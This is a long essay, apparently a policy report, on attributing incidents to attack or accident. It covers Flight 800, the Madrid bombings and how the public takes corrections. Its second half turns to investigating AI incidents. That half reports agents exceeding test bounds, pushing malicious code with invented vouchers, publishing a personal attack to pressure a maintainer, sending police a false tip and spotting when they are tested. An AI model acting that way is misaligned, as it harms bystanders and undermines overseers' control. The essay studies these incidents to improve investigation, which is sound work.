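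The longer investigators stay silent about a cause, the more harm the silence does. Eight months after Flight 800 exploded, neither inquiry had finished, and almost half the people in an NBC poll believed there was a cover-up. In the Air India case, leaks about the pilots spread in the absence of an official explanation, and investigators complained that some witnesses had become less willing to talk.

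### A worked example

Suppose an official has to say "attack", "accident" or "not known". Let p be the probability of an attack. A correct statement costs nothing, and the other costs are invented numbers:

- Saying "attack" costs 20 if it was really an accident, so the expected cost is 20 × (1 − p).
- Saying "accident" costs 100 if it was really an attack, so the expected cost is 100 × p.
- Saying "not known" costs 2 either way.

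The official should choose the statement with the lowest expected loss. "Accident" beats "not known" only if 100p is less than 2, so p must be below 0.02. "Attack" beats it only if 20 × (1 − p) is less than 2, so p must be above 0.90. "Not known" is best between those limits.

With Schiliro's figure of a 10 percent chance of an attack, the expected cost is 18 for saying "attack", 10 for saying "accident" and 2 for saying "not known". Those odds could justify an immediate investigation, as he argued, but not an announcement of either cause.

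If the loss from silence is 10 instead of 2, the limits move to 0.10 and 0.50. If it is more than about 16.7, silence is never best. The two errors have the same expected loss when 100p equals 20 × (1 − p), which happens when p is one in six and each loss is about 16.7. An official for whom silence is worse than that should therefore say "attack" whenever the probability of an attack is above one in six. The threshold is this low because a missed attack is treated as five times as bad as a false alarm.

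A safety official might weigh the errors the other way round, worrying most that wrongly calling a crash an attack will stop people looking for a defect in hundreds of similar aircraft. The table shows the result of swapping the weights given to the two errors.

| False "attack" | False "accident" | "Not known" | Say "accident" below | Say "attack" above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
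| 20 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Two honest officials could make different statements from the same evidence. If the harm from silence is 2 and the chance of an attack is 5 percent, the first should say "not known" and the second "accident". If the harm from silence is 20 and the chance of an attack is 50 percent, one should say "attack" and the other "accident".

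The cost of silence is also a partial defence of Marion Blakey, who called the crash of Flight 587 an accident before anyone had played a flight recorder. She could hardly have put the chance of an attack below 2 percent. But the public was frightened two months after September 11, so silence had a high cost, and at a cost of 10 she would have needed only to put the chance below 10 percent. The officials who dismissed terrorism on the first evening of the 2003 blackout could make the same defence. Still, they all had the lower-cost option of saying that they had found no sign of an attack and were still looking.

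Nobody can measure p to two decimal places, and the costs are guesses. The ratios between them matter more than the exact figures.

### A separate threshold for each decision

An official also has to decide whether to preserve evidence, protect the public and hand the case to the police. These decisions should not all require the same level of proof.

For a yes-or-no decision, let C be the cost of acting needlessly after an accident, and L the cost of failing to act after an attack. Acting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when p is above C ÷ (C + L). The numbers in this table are again only illustrations:

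| Decision | C | L | Act when p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preserve evidence | 1 | 99 | 0.01 |
| Take short protective measures | 5 | 95 | 0.05 |
| Hand the case to the police | 30 | 70 | 0.30 |
| Announce an attack | 18 | 2 | 0.90 |

The last row repeats the first example. Wrongly calling an event an attack leads to a loss 18 greater than silence would have, and silence after a real attack leads to a loss of 2.

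Officials need the least evidence of an attack to justify preserving evidence, because doing so takes few resources, safety investigators need the material anyway, and it may be impossible to replace if lost. Officials can also start protective measures early if they can end them early. After Flight 587 crashed, New York closed most of its bridges for only a few hours. Closing them for a month would have required much stronger evidence of an attack.

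US law has no procedure for reversing a handoff, so an Attorney General should wait for more evidence than the words "may have" strictly require. Even so, a handoff should require much less evidence than announcing an attack.

The public may take a handoff to the FBI as an announcement that a crime occurred. When newspapers expected the FBI to take over the EgyptAir case, they read it as a sign of sabotage. If officials hand over a case when they think the chance of a crime is 30 percent, and say nothing else, many people will assume it is closer to 90 percent. The Attorney General could reduce this problem by explaining that the legal test requires only a reasonable indication of a crime.

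The case for some actions doesn't depend on how likely an attack is. The NTSB's fuel-tank recommendations of December 1996 would have made aircraft safer whether or not someone had bombed Flight 800.

### The Madrid bombings

Ten bombs exploded on four commuter trains in Madrid on the morning of 11 March 2004, three days before a general election. They killed more than 190 people. Everyone knew it was an attack, but not who had done it. The government of José María Aznar blamed ETA, an armed Basque separatist group. The bombers were jihadists inspired by al-Qaeda.

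ETA was a reasonable first suspect. Levitt, writing for the Washington Institute, noted that police had arrested two of its members in December for plotting to bomb trains, and two others on 29 February with more than 1,000 pounds of explosives meant for Madrid. According to a US embassy cable published by Scoop, ETA specialists in the Spanish police had expected the group to strike before the election.

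But Levitt also pointed out that ETA usually gave a warning, and nobody had received one. Its deadliest known bombing had killed 21 people. An official who thought that morning that ETA was 80 percent likely to be guilty could reasonably have called it the main suspect, but could not reasonably have said there was "no doubt", as interior minister Ángel Acebes did.

The evidence soon began to change, as Graff (2004), in *Truth or Consequence*, set out:

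- Around noon on Thursday the government claimed to have hard evidence, because the dynamite was supposedly a type that ETA habitually used. This was false.
- By the afternoon, police knew that a van they had found that morning contained detonators and an Arabic-language tape.
- At 3:51 p.m. the intelligence service wrote that it was "almost certain" ETA was responsible. It based this on ETA's earlier plots, and noted that no expert had yet analysed the explosive.
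- At 5:29 p.m. foreign minister Ana Palacio told all Spanish embassies that the interior ministry had confirmed ETA's responsibility.
- At 2:30 p.m. on Saturday Acebes said there were two lines of inquiry but that ETA was the priority. By 8 p.m. he was announcing the arrests of three Moroccans.

Palacio had also told reporters that ETA was responsible, according to the cable published by Scoop. She was more careful after police found the van. She then said that "all the objective elements" pointed to ETA but that the authorities had not ruled out other possibilities, according to The Independent's *Spain says it's still blaming Eta*.

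### Allies who relied on Spain's word

The UN Security Council met at 12:35 p.m. on Thursday in New York, early evening in Madrid, and adjourned five minutes later. In that time it adopted a resolution condemning the attacks "perpetrated by the terrorist group ETA" (United Nations, 2004). Leopold reported that all 15 members voted in favour although they could not check the charge.

Within a week the resolution was an embarrassment. Deen (2004), in *U.N. Loses Face Over Hurried Vote on Spain Bombing*, reported that Secretary-General Kofi Annan stopped just short of criticising Spain for misleading the Council. The lawyer O'Donnell (2006), in *Naming and Shaming*, asked what evidence the Council should need before it blames anyone, and how easily a government can manipulate the Council. The resolution would have condemned the bombings just as strongly without naming ETA.

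Blaming ETA early had a more practical effect in Germany, where the federal criminal police had to judge whether their own country was also in danger. They relied mainly on what Spain told them about the explosives when they assumed that ETA was responsible. Spanish investigators first named Titadyn, which ETA had often used, then Goma 2 Eco, which they said ETA also used. They did not admit that this second claim was false until Monday, the day after the election, according to DW's *Spain Allegedly Misled Germany Over Bombings* (2004). If a jihadist group had been planning to attack Germany that weekend, the police there would have been looking for the wrong group.

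### Did the government lie?

Aznar's government had a motive to blame ETA. About 90 percent of Spaniards had opposed the Iraq war, which Aznar supported, and voters might have seen a jihadist attack as a consequence of it. An attack by ETA would have helped his People's Party, which took a hard line against the group. *Blame games* (Miller, 2022) treats Madrid as a case of "malattribution", in which leaders deliberately blame the wrong group.

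Some of the evidence is damaging to the government. Aznar telephoned newspaper editors to insist that ETA was guilty. Jorge Dezcallar, then head of the intelligence service, has said that the government asked him to state publicly on 13 March that investigators were still looking at ETA, even though police had arrested suspects linked to al-Qaeda. The head of the bomb disposal unit says he was certain by Thursday afternoon that al-Qaeda was responsible. However, he made this claim publicly many years later, and it is hard to reconcile with the intelligence note of 3:51 p.m.

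Miller concedes that the evidence of intent is only "suggestive". A parliamentary commission later concluded that the government had manipulated information for electoral reasons, but by then Aznar's party had lost its majority. Jesús Barquín Sanz, a criminologist in Granada, told Graff that he saw a "pre-established mind-set" rather than conscious manipulation.

The worked example shows why the government might have chosen to blame ETA either way. Saying "not known" for three days would have done the public little harm, because the police were already following both leads. But the governing party faced an election on Sunday, and admitting doubt could lose it votes at once, while a false accusation would lose votes only if the truth came out in time. That made it tempting to name ETA on much weaker evidence than the public interest justified. The fear of losing votes could have influenced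 what ministers believed as well as what they said.

### Did blaming ETA decide the election?

The Socialists won with 42.6 percent of the vote to the People's Party's 37.7, although the People's Party had led the published polls. Miller cites a study by the economist José Montalvo that compared people who voted before the bombings with those who voted after, and found that the attacks had an important effect. But the first group voted before both the bombings and the false accusation, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

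The pollster Michavila (2005), in *War, Terrorism and Elections*, estimated that the attacks brought 1.7 million extra people to the polls and led another 1.1 million to change their vote. He concluded that the attacks, the Iraq war and an existing desire for change were all necessary for the result. Anger about how the government handled information reinforced their effect.

The polls he collected are mixed evidence of that anger. In one, 62 percent believed that the government had hidden information for electoral reasons. In another, when asked how the attacks had affected the result, only 8.2 percent said that voters had punished the government for manipulation, while 18.9 percent said that voters had punished it for the Iraq war. The second poll recorded only one answer per person, so it probably understates how many people thought manipulation had played some part.

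*The 2004 Election in Spain* (Lago and Montero, 2006) makes the strongest case for a small effect. It argues that the two parties were in a "technical tie" before the bombings, since some polls put the gap within the margin of error. It then uses a post-election survey of 2,929 people to estimate how people would have voted if the handling of information and the link with Iraq had not influenced them. Among voters for the two main parties, the Socialists' estimated share was 1.4 points lower without the first influence, 1.3 points lower without the second and 2.7 points lower without both.

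These numbers are small, but the Socialists' lead was small too, with about 53 percent of the votes cast for the two main parties. Subtracting 1.4 points would have left them narrowly ahead, and subtracting 2.7 would have left them almost tied. On this rough calculation, blaming ETA lost the government votes but probably did not decide the election on its own.

The survey was too skewed to give very precise estimates. In it, the Socialists beat the People's Party by about 66 to 34, a far wider margin than in the real election. People who had switched sides may also have given reasons that sounded good afterwards. Lago and Montero warned against treating their estimates as exact. They also found that anger about the information had led some people to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home, which would make the total electoral damage to the government somewhat larger.

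José Juan Toharia, who ran the polling company Demoscopia, told Graff that at 5 p.m. on Saturday the People's Party still had just enough support to finish first, and that its support collapsed after Acebes announced the arrests. But the arrests both exposed the government's error and made the link with Iraq much more believable, so the timing does not show which of the two mattered more.

### Twenty years of argument

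The false accusation against ETA persisted after the election. DW's *Spain's painful anniversary* reports that even after a court convicted members of an al-Qaeda-inspired group in 2007, people continued to claim that ETA had been involved or that the Spanish state had organised a cover-up. The Irish Times' *How fake news about the Madrid bombings continues to divide Spanish politics* (2024) cites an estimate by the academic Víctor Sampedro that one in three Spaniards still believes ETA played some part.

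The original statement has harmed people who had no say in it. A radio presenter accused one of the investigation's senior police officers of complicity in the bombings, and the officer's wife killed herself under the strain. A woman whose son had died on the trains rejected the conspiracy theory, and passers-by shouted abuse at her for it.

What Acebes said on the first day is only partly to blame for all this. Politicians in Aznar's party, the newspaper El Mundo and the radio station COPE promoted the theory for years. Ara's *The PP of the 11-M continues obsessed with ETA* reported that in March 2026 Jaime Mayor Oreja, a former interior minister, was still saying that someone had carried out the attack "to change the political direction of Spain". But the first statements gave the theory official backing and gave the party a reason to keep defending it.

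*Why did the Madrid train bombings divide, not unite Spaniards?* (Elcano Royal Institute, 2015) notes that the London bombings of July 2005 did not divide British society in the same way, and attributes Spain's division to rival claims about who was to blame. It must also have helped that Britain, unlike Spain, had no general election three days after the attack.

### Why corrections only partly work

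Psychologists have often found that people keep using a false explanation after someone has withdrawn it, which they call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment in which people read that a waterworks has shut down because a company dumped toxic chemicals, and then read that there was no evidence against the company. Many still think the company should take responsibility.

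This resembles an investigation quite closely, since the false claim is about what caused an event. Withdrawing the claim leaves the event unexplained, and the old explanation still fits the facts people remember. Officials who say only "it was not a bomb" should therefore expect some people to keep believing it was.

They can improve their chances by repeating the original claim when they correct it. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, the false explanation had significantly less influence when the correction reminded readers of it. Corrected beliefs also drift back over time. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* tested several kinds of correction in two experiments. Corrections that gave both the false details and the true ones lasted best, though the advantage was modest.

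In Spain, that would have meant saying plainly that the government had wrongly blamed ETA and that a jihadist cell had planted the bombs. Instead, according to Miller, members of the party soon began to claim that ETA and al-Qaeda had worked together.

Corrections may work better for people than for events. In the experiments in *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), participants formed an impression of a man called John from 27 statements. One statement accused him of something discreditable, such as an affair with his best friend's wife, and the researchers later withdrew it for some participants. The experiments found only mixed evidence that the withdrawn accusation still lowered participants' opinion of him. This is mildly encouraging for anyone an investigator wrongly names, but John was fictional, and participants had not seen a week of news coverage about him.

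After a correction, people still tend to remember who was wrong. In the three studies reported in *Is trust a zero-sum game?* (2025), between 81 and 86 percent of participants remembered which source had made an error.

### How people respond to "we don't know"

The research on admitting uncertainty is less consistent, and most of it concerns health rather than attacks or accidents. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025), a review, describes the most relevant finding, from work by Batteux and colleagues on COVID-19 vaccines. Participants heard a government representative describe how well a vaccine worked, either with confidence or with some uncertainty, and later learned that it worked less well than described. Trust generally fell, but less among people who had heard the uncertain description.

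A first statement about a crash carries a similar risk, because new evidence may soon contradict it. The finding suggests that admitting doubt may not help on the first day, but it reduces the harm if the first impression turns out to be wrong.

Admitting doubt may also make a speaker seem more honest but less competent, according to earlier work cited in *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* (2024), though many studies have found no effect on trust. The effect may also differ by country. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (2025) reports similar trials in Norway and the United States. Showing a margin of error alongside a plain description of the uncertainty made the information seem less trustworthy to Norwegians but had no clear effect on Americans.

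These results conflict with the claim in *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* (2025) that being open about the evidence does not undermine trust. A safer claim is that openness usually does little harm. False certainty seems worse. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* cites research in which people were more likely to mistrust denials of uncertainty and promises of absolute safety than admissions of doubt. It also warns that where trust is already low, people may see an admission of doubt as a way of avoiding responsibility.

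So saying the cause is "not known" has a drawback, but probably a small one if officials also say what they have checked and what they will check next. In the trials in Norway and the United States, however, stating uncertainty also made people less willing to wear glasses as protection against COVID-19. After a possible attack, an official who admits doubt about the cause should explain separately why a precaution is still worth taking. Otherwise, people may assume they can ignore an order to leave the station because nobody is sure there was a bomb.

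## Who would lead when an AI incident could be misuse, malfunction or autonomous behaviour?

If an AI agent disrupted an American hospital's network in late 2026, the FBI would probably lead the investigation at first, because the damage would look like a hacker's work. None of the main laws on AI incidents in the United States, the European Union or California gives a safety body priority in an investigation. The company that developed the AI would hold much of the evidence, whichever agency led.

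### Three causes that can combine

An AI incident can result from misuse, where a person intends the harm; malfunction, where an error produces it; or autonomous behaviour, where the system takes a harmful action that nobody instructed.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Who holds the evidence | Who would claim the case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Prompts that ask for the harmful act, or a login from a stolen account | The developer or the company running the agent. With a downloadable model, perhaps only the user | The police |
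| Malfunction | A wrong setting, bad data or a recent software change, and the same error when engineers repeat the run | The organisation using the system, its software supplier and the developer | The industry's regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration for a medical device |
| Autonomous behaviour | A complete log with no instruction to do harm, and similar actions when investigators replay the run on the same model version | Mainly the developer | No obvious body. The developer, a government AI institute and the police all might |

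Incidents often have more than one cause. Between May and August 2026, four hacking groups used AI models in attacks, often by telling the models that the work was authorised security testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The hackers misused the models, but the models' safeguards also failed, and arresting the hackers would not fix those safeguards.

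Errors can also combine with autonomous behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that the test was a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected it to the internet by mistake.

An agent's owner may hold the decisive evidence. In one case outside testing, a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published an article attacking him personally to make him change his mind. Anthropic (2026) treats this as autonomous behaviour. To confirm that, investigators would need the owner's instructions to the agent, because the article alone cannot show whether somebody asked for it.

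### What happened in the UK test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an incident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave seven models the hacking challenge of finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyberattacks off.

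In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. It then noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It submitted malicious code to an unrelated GitHub project, expecting the machine to download software from there. It also invented people to vouch for the code and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

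AISI wrongly told the model in its instructions that the intended solution was off limits, which made the challenge very hard to solve within the rules. But in some other runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed. "Autonomous behaviour" is therefore the best description of the attack, though the faulty instructions and the open internet connection made it easier.

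The attack would have looked to the maintainer like an ordinary attempt by a criminal to plant malware. Police who began with his evidence would have searched for a human hacker. Only the logs, which AISI held, could show that nobody had told the agent to attack.

### Two investigations of the same run

AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The agents' unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier and went unnoticed because nobody was monitoring the runs live.

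AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and later about 40,000 older transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI also worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there. Removing it protected other users, but investigators need to copy such material first because it may be evidence.

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. AISI had set up the test and Anthropic had built the model, so neither was a neutral investigator. They had also discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

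They did share evidence well. A small number of researchers at both organisations could read the unredacted transcripts within three months, far sooner than the NTSB got its copies of the Flight 800 witness summaries. Both organisations also published facts that embarrassed them. AISI admitted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

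All this depended on goodwill. AISI gets access to advanced models under voluntary agreements, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. AISI is also giving its transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for independent review. METR is separately investigating Anthropic's four earlier incidents under a contract with the company. Anthropic has promised wide access and lets its staff share confidential information. But the agreement initially runs for eight weeks and both sides must agree to extend it, whereas the NTSB does not need Boeing's consent to keep investigating a Boeing aircraft.

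METR's involvement helped uncover a fourth incident before METR had reported anything. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### What the replays showed

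Unlike air crash investigators, people investigating an AI model can restart it from a saved point, change one fact and see what it does. AISI and Anthropic both did this with Mythos 5, using simulated responses in place of the internet.

Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic restarted the model from early points in the run, the model began the attack in 83 percent of replays. That fell to 13 percent after Anthropic inserted a warning about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggested that the model had a kind of "momentum".

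*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's version. The researchers restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its work so far to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every replay. Yet when the researchers asked it directly about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Adding a section marked "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 replays.

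Anthropic intervened earlier in the run than AISI did, which probably explains why its figure was 13 percent and AISI's was 100 percent. A warning seems to work much better before the model has committed to an attack. An investigator who replayed only the last few minutes of the run might wrongly conclude that nothing could have prevented the attack.

AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and four other models in 8 percent or less. Models from more than one developer therefore showed the behaviour. These figures do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use, because every scenario began with a record of failed attempts and the filters were off.

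The replays left important questions open. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as simulated, on poor grounds. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. AISI said this might be "motivated reasoning", but could not confirm it without information about how Anthropic had trained the model. The written reasoning also comes from the system under investigation, and nobody can fully check it.

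It is also unclear whether newer models are safer. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often, but they also recognised more often that their behaviour was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether this greater awareness explained the drop in attacks.

A replay in which nothing goes wrong is weak evidence that the model was not at fault. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs, ten replays will miss the problem about 90 percent of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Investigators would need 299 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. They would also need the exact version of the model, which the developer may have since replaced.

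### The rules in late 2026

Congress has passed no general law on reporting AI incidents. A 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents, PPD-41, comes closest to naming a lead agency. It puts the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, in charge of investigating who was responsible. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), leads in helping victims protect and restore their systems. The directive covers any event that endangers a network, whether or not anyone intended it, so it could apply to an AI agent acting on its own. But it doesn't make any agency responsible for finding out why the agent acted as it did.

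Most of the other rules are about reporting:

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks | Developers | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code sets two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
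| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Providers | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days, or 10 after a death and two after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU's NIS2 directive on network security | Hospitals and other essential services | A national cybersecurity team or authority | An early warning in 24 hours and a fuller notice in 72 |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure | CISA | 72 hours, under a rule that CISA failed to finish by its October 2025 deadline |

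The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems contain the most useful provision for investigators. A provider must investigate a serious incident, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This resembles the duty to preserve evidence in US aviation law, except that the company under suspicion does the first investigation. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

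California's reporting deadlines apply to a narrow set of incidents. Loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if the model deceives its own developer to evade controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Mythos 5 deceived a stranger on GitHub and injured nobody, so a Californian laboratory would probably not have had to report the same incident.

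A broader duty would also have helped when a Claude model, during a test, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny, the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

### The first 72 hours at a hospital

Suppose a hospital group in California uses an AI agent to manage staff logins. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, the agent starts disabling doctors' and nurses' accounts, then shuts down the backup system that could restore the accounts. Staff cannot open test results, and ambulances have to go to other hospitals. The log shows a single instruction, from an administrator's account, to remove inactive users.

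An intruder might have taken over that account and deleted other instructions from the log. A faulty staff list might have marked everyone as inactive. Or the agent might have shut down the backup because it kept restoring the accounts the agent was trying to remove. The last two could both be true, since a bad list would explain the disabled accounts but not why the backup was shut down.

| Time | What should happen | Who can do it |
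| --- | --- | --- |
| First hour | Cut off the agent, switch to paper records and copy the logs before restoring anything | The hospital |
| Hours 1 to 6 | Call the FBI and CISA, and ask the software supplier and the AI's developer to save their records | The hospital, then the FBI |
| Hours 6 to 24 | Find out whether the agent is disabling accounts elsewhere, and suspend its power to do so | The supplier and the developer |
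| Day 2 | Trace the administrator's login, check the staff list and replay the run on an isolated network | The FBI, the hospital's engineers and the developer |
| Day 3 | Publish the confirmed facts and warn other users | The hospital and the agencies, through one agreed spokesperson |

If copying the logs would delay treatment, patients have to come first. Otherwise, copying the logs should come before restoring the computers, because a restored machine may overwrite the record of what the agent did.

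Federal law requires many companies that store or transmit electronic data to preserve records for 90 days when a government agency asks, while the agency seeks a court order. The FBI can use this power on the first day. It probably covers prompts and account records. It is less clear whether it would oblige a developer to keep an old version of a model available for replays, so investigators should ask for that explicitly.

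Suspending the agent at other hospitals is harder because no US agency has an obvious power to order the developer to do it within hours. The supplier and developer would have to decide. As with other short protective measures, they should need little evidence to act. The other hospitals could manage logins by hand for a few days, but waiting could shut down a second hospital.

The reporting rules would add little on the first day. California's reporting duty might not apply unless somebody had been hurt. In the EU, NIS2 would require the hospital to send an early warning within 24 hours, including whether it suspected a malicious act. It is reasonable to ask for this so early because reporting a suspicion to an authority does not publicly attribute the incident to anyone.

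By the second day, investigators could compare the explanations properly. If the administrator's login came from an unfamiliar computer, the police would have a strong lead. If the agent disabled everyone's access only when it had the faulty list, the list was probably to blame for the loss of access. If the agent still attacked the backup with a correct list, the model would need urgent attention whether or not there was an intruder.

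The FBI should lead the search for an intruder, but it should not control the engineers' access to the logs. The FBI and the engineers could share one evidence store, as the 2003 blackout investigators did, with the FBI keeping a separate file on any suspect. On the third day, investigators might honestly say that the agent had disabled the accounts, that nobody yet knew whether a person had told it to, and that hospitals using the same agent should revoke its permission to remove users.

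### An NTSB for AI

In June 2023, OODA Loop's *Is it time for an AI NTSB* called it surprising that the idea of an AI investigation board had gained little support. By November 2026, a bipartisan bill in Congress proposed a review board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The bill followed a series of technology outages, which suggests that its sponsors were thinking about failures as well as attacks.

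The United States tried something similar in 2022, when DHS set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled partly on the NTSB, with members from government and industry. The board could not compel anyone to testify, but it still published a harsh report on the mistakes that had let Chinese hackers into email accounts hosted by Microsoft. In January 2025 DHS dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. A new board would need to be established by statute, as the NTSB is, so that a department could not end an investigation by dismissing the investigators.

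The best argument for a board is that no one else's main job is to find the cause. The FBI looks for a culprit, CISA helps the victim recover, and the developer has a commercial interest in the answer. A board could also recommend changes before it knew the cause, as the NTSB did with fuel tanks in 1996.

Staffing an AI board would be difficult. The NTSB had 416 employees in September 2025, down from 445 in the 2024 budget year, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. It leads or supports more than 1,000 domestic investigations with a staff of about that size. An AI board would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the companies it investigated, which can pay far more. It would also need AI to read the evidence. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that its first-stage scan had flagged, and no board could employ enough people to do that by hand. A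 board could at least use a model from a company other than the one under investigation.

An AI investigation board would therefore depend on developers' engineers, much as the NTSB depends on Boeing's. The NTSB's party system would be a sensible starting point. But companies do not always volunteer important evidence, as Boeing's late disclosure of its fuel-tank study showed, so the board should be able to demand documents and search transcripts itself.

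A board would also need limits on what it investigates. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in one set of tests, and a board that had to investigate every such action would have little time for other work. It could investigate cases that caused serious harm and a sample of near misses. Transport cases could stay with the NTSB, which already investigates vehicles without a crew. In October 2026 the NTSB issued six recommendations on uncrewed vessels after finding that one operated by a government agency had been hard to detect and inadequately monitored.

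Copying the aviation handoff rule exactly would be a mistake. It depends on an intentional criminal act, and in an AI incident somebody may have typed a criminal instruction that had little to do with the worst damage. If the police took over, the board would still need to replay the run and warn other users, so the law should guarantee that it can do both. The law should also let the lead return to the board if the criminal case collapsed.

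### Where the comparison with a crash breaks down

Unlike a crashed plane, an AI model that disrupts one hospital may still be running in thousands of other places. The damage can also spread between copies. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The NTSB can take physical possession of wreckage. An AI board would usually have to ask the developer for access to the model, and the developer could change it overnight for good reasons, such as preventing more harm. The law could require the company to keep a frozen copy for investigators while it repaired the version customers use. Anyone can get a copy of a downloadable model to test, but the prompts may exist only on the attacker's computer, and the developer cannot switch the model off.

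The harm may also continue while agencies argue about who leads. The wreck of Flight 800 could do no more damage while the FBI and the NTSB disagreed, but an AI agent could disable another hospital during a similar dispute. Whoever can stop the agent should therefore do so immediately, without waiting for a lead agency, but this should not entitle them to lead the investigation. AISI stopped its agents within an hour of the alert because it was running them. A hospital could disconnect its own agent just as fast, but only the supplier or the developer could disconnect everyone else's.
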